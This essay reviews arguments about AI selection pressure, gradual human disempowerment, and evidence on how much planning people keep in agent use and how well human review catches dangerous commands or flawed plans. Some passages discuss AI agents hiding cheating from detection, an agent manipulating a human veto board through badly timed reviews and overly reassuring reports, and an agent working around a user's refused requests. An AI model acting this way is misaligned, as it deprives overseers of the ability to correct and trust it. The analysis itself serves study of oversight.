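AI systems may improve by design, which can support either side of the argument. Boudry and Friederich think it makes AI development less Darwinian, while a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives it as a reason to fear much faster evolution, since there is no need to wait for useful mutations.

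Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. One useful measurement would be the number of unauthorised copies of a system that are running. If the variants that spread furthest were the ones people had tried hardest to delete, that would be strong evidence for Hendrycks's fear. It would be evidence against his fear if unauthorised copies kept dying out.

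### A model with customers in it

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023) that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He asked for a model that assumes that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that they can offer AI agents the kind of contracts that make human agents work in their employer's interest. Cowen said that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

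It is easy to build a small model with the first assumption. Suppose agents with loose rules earn more, so in each round companies copy them at a rate that is higher by a fraction *a*. But in each round companies also catch a share *q* of the loose agents cheating, and retire them. The number of loose agents for each strict one then changes by a factor of

(1 + *a*)(1 − *q*).

If *a* is 0.1, loose agents die out when companies catch more than about 9%. At 20%, for example, the factor is 0.88. If companies catch only 5%, the factor is 1.045 and loose agents slowly take over.

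Hendrycks and his critics could therefore both be right, but about different traits. Companies quickly find out if an agent insults customers, but they are less likely to notice if it misleads suppliers, and they may not count dropping the villages as misconduct. An agent that hides its cheating also lowers *q*, so a company that punishes only the cheating it catches may favour agents that hide it.

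Cowen's contracts are limited in a similar way. They can reward only what the employer measures, and they work only if the agent has something to gain or lose.

Hendrycks's critics accept the three conditions, so those stand. The account of AI agents being promoted from handling emails to setting strategy also stands, because it assumes only that agents are useful and that companies want to save money. But it does not follow, as a general rule, that selection makes AI systems selfish. That inference holds for profitable traits that people seldom detect, and it could hold more widely if AI systems reproduced without human control.

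The evidence from current models is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest in the vending simulations but earned less, as Hendrycks would predict. However, Anthropic's newer models proved less reckless than Claude Mythos 5, which suggests that developers can remove a fault once they find it. The market would provide better evidence. Hendrycks's case would be stronger if customers kept moving to agents with known records of cheating because those agents were more profitable, and weaker if developers regularly lost business when cheating was exposed.

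### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without selfish AI or a sudden takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions have needed people's work and cooperation to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

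Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. Good wages in the meantime would not rule this out, because in one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation.

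In culture, ideas have needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, the posts became part of later training data, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The example offers only limited support, since Sydney still owed its fame to people who enjoyed sharing it.

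States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can quietly soften a bad rule. A state with an automated police force or civil service would lose these checks. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

A hypothetical budget shows how the incentive can change. A government collects 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on AI profits. It is considering a plan to divert water and electricity from towns to data centres, which would lower wages by 10% and raise AI profits by 20%. The government would lose 8 and gain 4, so it has a financial reason to protect the towns. Later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects 20 from wages and 80 from AI profits. The same plan would now cost it 2 and bring in 16. The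 officials may care about the towns as much as before, but they now have a financial reason to approve the plan.

### How losses spread

An institution that stops serving people may already have influence over the other institutions they would use to repair it. If the delivery company replaced its village drivers with self-driving vans and then dropped the villages, the villagers could ask the council to require a rural service. But by then the company might be the council's largest taxpayer and the local newspaper's largest advertiser. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

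Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the villagers would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This would be value drift without goal drift, because every AI system could follow its instructions throughout.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that institutions neglect people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A defender could answer that these countries still rely on most of their citizens' work and taxes. Neither side can use past cases to settle whether institutions built when states needed their people would outlast that need.

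Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show that institutions were replacing people, but not that people had lost influence as a result. To test that, researchers could compare regions where labour's share of income falls quickly with similar regions where it doesn't. The argument would gain support if laws and services in the first group came to reflect residents' wishes less. It would become doubtful if residents kept their influence for many years while their economic role shrank.

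### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios treat people too much as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it. People form opinions about what is happening to them and then organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. People whose jobs depend on AI might organise on the other side, which could lead to serious conflict.

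Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Disempowerment might then be severe in one place and mild in another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear it will be "global and permanent". The largest disruption might even come before the technology, if enough people act in expectation of it, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

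This is a fair criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. And a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance has its best chance early, before AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, which is when the danger is hardest to see. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that keep more people in charge fall behind their rivals.

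The evidence would support Jedlička if workers kept the rules they had won through protest even after they became replaceable, or if countries continued to differ widely in how much they delegated to AI without the cautious ones falling behind. It would support Kulveit and colleagues if companies dropped their promises as soon as they no longer needed the protesters.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a different objection, that delegation alone doesn't show that people will be permanently disempowered. For that to happen, AI systems would have to take over important decisions, people would have to lose meaningful influence as a result, and they would then have to lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions able to change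 the arrangement. If organisations took a decision back from AI systems after years of delegation, at a reasonable cost, that would be good evidence against permanence, while repeated failures to do so would be evidence for it.

### Crises that crowd out planning

Organisations may also become too busy to take decisions back from AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen through policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, less visible risks. Sahoo expects advanced AI systems to make this habit worse by amplifying whatever attracts attention. Institutions would then need fast answers, find human deliberation too slow, and delegate more. Experts on long-term problems would be moved to emergencies or leave, until nobody could challenge the AI's recommendations.

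At the delivery company, a video of a driver throwing a parcel might get a million views. The manager spends the week dealing with it, and another video appears the next week. The analyst who was studying what the villages need now answers complaints, so when the agent proposes that the company stop delivering to the villages, no one can say what the company would lose.

Sahoo models people's capacity to contest decisions, *C*, as

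*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *αu*ₜ).

*D* is the share of decisions that people delegate, and *u* is 1 in a year when the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions and never uses its remaining capacity loses 13% of that capacity a year and has about a quarter left after ten years. If it keeps using its capacity, it has about two thirds left after the same period. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after about 18 years, or about 25 with standard safeguards.

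These dates are not very reliable. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. In the first example, rebuilding 13% of capacity each year would prevent any decline. Sahoo argues that institutions won't pay for this because rebuilding competes with crisis response and with cheaper AI. That may be true, but the equation assumes it. The values of *δ* and *α* are also rough, because Sahoo takes them partly from studies of outsourcing and individual skill loss, which measured different things over different periods.

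The mechanism is plausible and easier to check than most claims about gradual disempowerment. Sahoo suggests tracking how long experts stay in prevention jobs compared with crisis jobs, and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Fewer challenges could mean that the recommendations have improved, so a decline would be more worrying if mistakes had not also become rarer. It would count against the mechanism if agencies delegated routine work and used the time they saved to do more long-term planning.

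### One agent and no competitors

A monopoly or a single world government would not necessarily be safe either. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a single capable agent with a kind goal could have a reason to weaken human control even without rivals. The argument draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources.

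Suppose an agent's goal is the welfare of 1,000 villagers, and its plan would be worth 1 to each of them, or 1,000 in total. Five of the villagers sit on a board that can cancel the plan, which would reduce its value to zero. If there is a 20% chance that they will cancel it, the plan's expected value is 800. Anything that reduced the chance to 5% would raise this to 950. The agent would have no reason to harm the village, because the villagers' welfare is its goal. But it could make a veto less likely, while leaving the board's power to cancel intact, by scheduling the board's review for the busiest week of the year or writing such reassuring reports that nobody thought a review was necessary.

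A kind goal gives little protection against this manipulation, because very few people hold the veto. Even if the five board members lost everything the plan was worth to them by being manipulated, the total loss would be 5, against a gain of 150. Under simplifying assumptions, Clark finds that the goal deters such manipulation only if the share of people who hold the veto is at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would gain. Here those shares are 0.5% and 15%.

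The result changes if the agent's goal counts losing control as a harm to everyone. If each of the 1,000 villagers lost 0.2 when the board's veto became meaningless, the total loss would be at least 200 and the agent would leave the board alone. The result also changes if the agent thinks the board might be right. Clark's argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. An agent like Russell's, which is unsure what people want, would have a reason to welcome the review.

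Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from programming or long blind selection, not from intelligence alone. Clark's agent doesn't need such a drive, only the ability to work out that a cancelled plan achieves nothing. But Clark acknowledges that the argument shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is, and that researchers disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled.

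Experimenters could test this by giving agents a harmless goal and an easy way to make human review less likely, then varying the chance that reviewers would cancel the plan. If agents avoided review more often as the risk of cancellation rose, without being told to, that would support Clark. If they didn't try to avoid review even when they were confident in their goal and had a lot to lose, that would count against the argument.

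## How much of the planning do people still do?

In coding sessions, people still make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. There seems to be no comparable figure for people who run a company with agents, and no data on whether the 70% is rising or falling.

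### Counting decisions

In a coding session, a person types a prompt, Claude works on it by reading files, editing code and running commands, and the person then types another. A typical session has about four of these turns. Anthropic had an AI classifier read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions. The classifier sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (such as which files to change or what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of the planning and of the execution in each session.

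That definition of planning is close to high-level planning, except that it leaves out when to change course. But the decisions are usually much smaller than the decision to drop the villages. A programmer who asks for a web page where customers can pick a longer delivery window is planning by this definition, but somebody at the company had already decided to offer longer windows, and that decision isn't in the transcript.

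Large and small decisions also count the same. Suppose the delivery manager's session with the agent contains ten planning decisions. The manager makes seven, such as using last year's data, leaving out December and putting the results on a map. The agent makes the other three, including the decision to stop serving remote addresses. The session scores 70%, the same as the average, even though the agent made the most important decision.

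Averaging over sessions can similarly hide what happens in long ones. Suppose users make 4 of the 5 planning decisions in each of nine short sessions, and 11 of the 55 in one long session. Their average share per session is 74%, but they make only 47 of the 100 decisions. So if users leave more of the planning to Claude in long sessions, their share of all planning decisions is lower than 70%.

Claude did more between prompts when it had more control. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Handing over the planning may lead Claude to take more actions, or people may hand over more of it on large, open-ended jobs, which take more actions anyway.

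Users can still be doing much of the planning when Claude's runs are long. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users the classifier rated as experts on the task, and about 5 for novices. An accountant who lists every rule that a bookkeeping script must enforce has done much of the planning in one prompt, and Claude can then work for a long time without asking anything.

Users who knew their subject also got better results. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved similar work of similar value. Users rated intermediate or above reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. These results are partly circular as evidence that good human planning improves the outcome, because the classifier treated precisely framed directions as one sign of expertise, so people who planned well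 were more likely to count as experts.

It is hard to check whether the classifier attributed decisions correctly, because no automatic record shows who made them. Anthropic did compare some of its other labels with automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. For decisions, it warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human readers to judge correctly. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it isn't clear which way that might bias the figure. A company that sells agents may want to show both that they can work alone and that customers stay in charge.

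The study's most serious limit is probably that it covers only interactive sessions, where someone is there to type. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. If a program starts an agent every night, nobody is present to make planning decisions, although somebody may have written detailed instructions in advance.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

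Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way.

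The newer style involves far fewer checks. Over 100 turns of 10 actions each, a beginner who approves every action by hand would look at 1,000 actions, at least briefly, and interrupt 5 times. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts at the average rate would step in 9 times. That could still be good oversight if the user watches the other 91 turns and sees no reason to step in, but the user might not be watching at all.

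The two rates could rise together for other reasons too. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in each turn, giving people more chances to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are probably keener and more skilled than those who give up after ten, so part of the difference may have been there from the start. Both rates also describe experienced users as a group, so the people who interrupt may mostly be those who still approve actions by hand, while those who switched to automatic approval may watch very little.

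Anthropic's reading is still plausible, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. It would be more convincing if experienced users interrupted much more often when a run was going wrong than when it was going well.

Only 5% of interruptions in a sample of 500,000 were to change the requirements. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to change what they asked for in roughly one turn in 200. People revise their aims more often than this, because they can also wait for Claude to finish and then ask for something different.

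Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches, and another 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Tomašev and colleagues wanted agents to behave roughly this way. A delivery agent that did so might have asked about the villages before it started planning.

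If Claude offers three approaches and the user picks the second, a classifier would probably attribute the decision to the user, even though Claude chose the options. So users may have formal but little real authority over some of the 70% attributed to them.

The February study also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks usually need more planning, so the drop is a little worrying. But involvement could mean anything from writing the plan to clicking "approve", and Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems.

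### Conversations outside coding

Nearly half of those single actions were in software engineering, where tests often show quickly whether the work is good. Tasks also differ in how much they leave the AI to decide. In a June report on how people use its products, Anthropic (2026) found that building a website leaves much more to Claude's judgement than translating a document, because the original text largely determines the translation.

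In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data, and published early results in August. A Stanford University group examined about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's general chat service. In nearly three quarters of them, people set the direction while Claude assisted. They usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word.

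This figure and the 70% from coding measure different things, since one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of decisions. A person who asks for a plan to cut late deliveries sets the direction of the conversation, but Claude can still make most of the planning decisions that follow.

The Stanford group also found that over half of the conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. People were most likely to bring it to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. They seem to still steer the important work they delegate, but they varied in how well they understood the results. The three-quarters figure therefore overstates the control of someone who directs the writing of a contract they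 can't understand.

The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, which makes this better evidence than the company's own studies. But they relied on Claude to classify every conversation and saw only the totals. Some of their questions had worked well in tests on a public collection of more casual chats but produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic also left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, so the study offers little evidence about how companies make decisions.

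People can also hand over judgements about what matters to them. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations and found that severe potential for disempowerment was rare. Its most common form was the potential for false beliefs about reality, and severe cases of people handing over their value judgements were even rarer.

People who did hand planning to an AI sometimes handed over a lot of it. Some users asked Claude what to say in their romantic relationships, over the course of 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and accepted its messages with little or no change. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

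Users gave such conversations above-average ratings, but those ratings are poor evidence that the users did the planning. People usually press the thumbs-up button before they find out how things went, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may want to defer to the AI.

The low rate doesn't show that people do most of their own planning either. The study looked only for delegation that could leave people acting against their own values, which is a much smaller category than delegation in general. Someone who lets Claude plan a whole holiday and likes the result has delegated nearly all the planning, but isn't disempowered in the study's sense.

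### What people want to hand over

A survey of 289 American adults who had used AI suggests that most people don't want to hand over everything. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) described 45 tasks from nine areas of life and showed each person one task from each area. They asked how much of each task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Only 15% of the answers were "the entire amount", while 26% were "a lot" and 16% were "none".

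The answers depended heavily on the task. For communication, such as translating or scheduling appointments, 25% wanted AI to do everything, compared with 11% for tasks at work. For mental health and emotional support, 10% wanted AI to do everything and 32% wanted it to do nothing.

The question was about how much of a task AI should do, not who should plan it, so the written comments are more useful here. One person wanted AI to find and coordinate times for appointments but to ask before confirming any. Another wanted it to act on its own but to get their approval for major changes. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", which is close to the weak form of the thesis.

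The survey offers limited evidence that people want the final say. About 66% of the comments asked AI to help or work alongside the person, and 48% asked it to do the task itself; some asked for both. Only 9% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. Many people may have taken that right for granted, as they would with a travel agent, but the survey can't distinguish them from people who didn't care.

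People wanted AI to do more when they trusted it more, and when they had already used it for the same task. If using AI makes people more willing to delegate, these preferences could change quickly. But each person took the survey only once, and people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried AI. The respondents were probably also keener on AI than the general public, since 62% had a positive attitude towards it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

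People's preferences may not determine what happens at work. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. But employers often choose how to do those tasks, and they have the incentives to delegate that Catalini and colleagues describe.

### Who decides a company's strategy?

No one seems to have published figures on how many strategic decisions companies leave to AI, although Kulveit and colleagues have called for them. The trials in which agents ran shops and cafés show that a company can hand over its strategy, but not how many ordinary companies do.

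The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Reorganising a workplace is a strategic decision, and people presumably made it, though perhaps with advice from AI. Because all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, the sample probably leaves out companies that tried AI and gave up on it.

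In Anthropic's account of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. They also found that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more.

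Longer meetings could mean that people do more of the strategy now that agents do more of the coding. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that the researchers hypothesize this because people have to talk to each other to settle questions of strategy. But the company also grew quickly, and growing companies tend to hold more meetings. Time spent in meetings is also a weak measure of control. The delivery company's partners, for example, could spend all day discussing three plans the agent had drawn up without thinking of any others.

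### People who manage agents, and agents that manage agents

The report by Wilmers and colleagues is also the source of the widely repeated figure that managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of work at Anthropic. News articles describe this figure differently. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it is the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", in which people organise and supervise agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relying on a *Guardian* article, calls it a share of employees' time.

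Those are different quantities, because employees also spend time in meetings and on other work outside Claude sessions. The period seems to be about a year, since Bot Mutiny describes 22% as more than double the share a year earlier. The six-month period in *Fortune* is for a fivefold rise in the number of code changes that engineers made. The figure is mainly about people managing agents, not agents managing other agents.

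Meta-work includes some high-level planning, but it can also hand some of that planning to agents. Hochstein lists examples from the report, such as writing specifications for runs with several agents, giving agents performance reviews, and having one agent check another's work. Writing a specification is planning. But employees have also built an agent that sorts requests from other agents. If such an agent chooses which questions reach a person, it also partly determines which decisions that person gets to make.

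Employees have good reason to want such an agent. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and they spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. At an assumed 250 words a minute, finance and accounting staff would need 43 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Engineers and researchers, whose agents wrote about 6.4 million words, would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

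To keep the high-level planning, people need to find the few lines in which an agent changed the strategy. They don't need to read all 6.4 million words, just as the owners of the delivery company don't need to read every delivery note. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children, one of whom asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. If agents are bad at telling people what is important, people may focus on execution and miss the planning decisions.

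Figures on agents directing other agents are scarcer. In the June coding study, only 5% of sessions were for testing code or orchestrating agents or automated pipelines, but the study excluded non-interactive use, which probably removed many of the relevant cases. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) gives figures for one small software business that runs many coding agents. In the first week of November, 57% of its spending on Claude went on turns that began with a message from another agent, and only about 20% went on turns started by people.

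This doesn't mean agents did most of the planning there. A person can start one turn with a detailed plan, and the agents can then exchange a hundred messages as they carry it out. Some of the messages at SoluTerminal were requests for a share of the machines' capacity, which takes very little planning. The figure also measures spending, and agent-started turns tended to be expensive because the median one included about 500,000 tokens of earlier text. Still, when most activity begins without a person, a study of what people type will miss much of it.

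### Is the human share falling?

No published series measures the human share of planning over time. The June study gives one average for its seven months, and the February study compares beginners with experienced users rather than one year with the next. Several related figures do track changes over time, and most suggest that agents are doing more on their own.

| Measure | Change over time | Why it isn't the human share of planning |
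|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic | From 5.4 to 3.3, August to December 2025 | People may have stepped in to fix details, not to change the plan |
| Length that only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 exceeds | From under 25 to over 45 minutes, October 2025 to January 2026, then some decline | A long run can follow a person's detailed plan |
| Share of Anthropic staff's Claude sessions spent managing agents | From 10% to 22%, apparently over a year | Managing agents includes writing plans for them |
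| Share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Rose between late 2024 and late 2025 | Most delegation isn't disempowering, and different people may have been giving ratings |

The fall in interventions is the most suggestive of these. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so people may have stepped in less because they had fewer mistakes to correct. In that case, they would have been supervising execution less, but their share of the planning could have stayed the same.

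In interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, its engineers said they kept most decisions about design and "taste" for themselves, but what they delegated was changing as models improved. Those interviews are a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The human share of planning could fall without changing the 70% figure. Suppose people make 70% of the planning decisions in interactive sessions and 20% in non-interactive ones. If non-interactive sessions grow from 10% to 50% of the total, people's average share across all sessions falls from 65% to 45%, but a study that covered only interactive sessions would still report 70%.

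The average share of planning that people do could rise or fall even if nobody changed how they delegate, because people may plan more of some kinds of work than others. The mix of work did change between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of coding sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

A useful series would therefore compare similar tasks from year to year, include non-interactive work, and keep the same classifier, since a newer model might attribute decisions differently. It would also have to give more weight to decisions with larger consequences, which is hard to do from transcripts but easier for a company to do itself. The delivery company's owners could list their twenty largest decisions each year and note who first proposed each one, which alternatives they saw, and whether anyone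 changed the plan before it went ahead.

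## Does human review catch bad plans and actions?

People who approve an agent's actions one by one miss most of the dangerous ones. They examine plans more closely, but in one experiment they still trusted most of the flawed plans. This is a problem for the weak form of the thesis, which depends on people noticing and stopping bad plans. People make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions, but this doesn't help if they approve the wrong plan.

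### One dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its automated check with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one of the agent's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

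The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table of their decisions.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people had reviewed only the commands that auto mode let through, they would have caught 6 of the 116 (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Catalini and colleagues worry that two AI systems will share blind spots, but a person and an AI system seem to share some too, perhaps because some dangerous commands look harmless.

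The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

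The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A developer who could lose their own database has more reason to read the prompt, though people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants customers to use auto mode, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so large that these limits probably don't reverse the result. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

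Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work, and an AI model graded the harm.

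Simon Willison, a software developer who discussed the Anthropic results on his blog, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That can be consistent with the case for auto mode, since someone who reviews one important change a day may read it much more carefully than someone answering their sixtieth prompt.

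### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence of how carefully they review. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

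Reading more carefully doesn't always help, because many permission prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One such prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but the prompt didn't show the contents of the script, which were dangerous.

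Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

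Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The survey relies on self-reports, and careless reviewers may not realize how often they skip close review.

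In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust. One person refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

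### People reject far more plans than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

This suggests that people pay closer attention to plans, which makes sense because plans come up less often than permission requests. A plan also describes the whole approach, usually in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of edits give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

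The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also seem to care most about the agent's direction. 34% gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% for testing. The most common reason they stepped in during the work was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

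But the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people catch bad plans. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and users reject 39. They may have rejected all 20 bad plans and 19 good ones, picked at random and caught about 8 bad ones, or rejected 39 good plans and approved every bad one.

A user may reject a plan only because they prefer, say, a different programming library or a shorter plan, or because they have changed their mind about the request. The delivery manager could reject the agent's plan because the vans leave too early, then approve a version with later departures that still leaves out the villages. Agents' plans may also be wrong more often than their single commands. To find out what reviewers catch, researchers need plans they already know are flawed.

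### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports such a test with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent planned six everyday tasks, such as changing money, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

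The participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the correct ones 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 21% of the time. They trusted most plans, whether correct or flawed.

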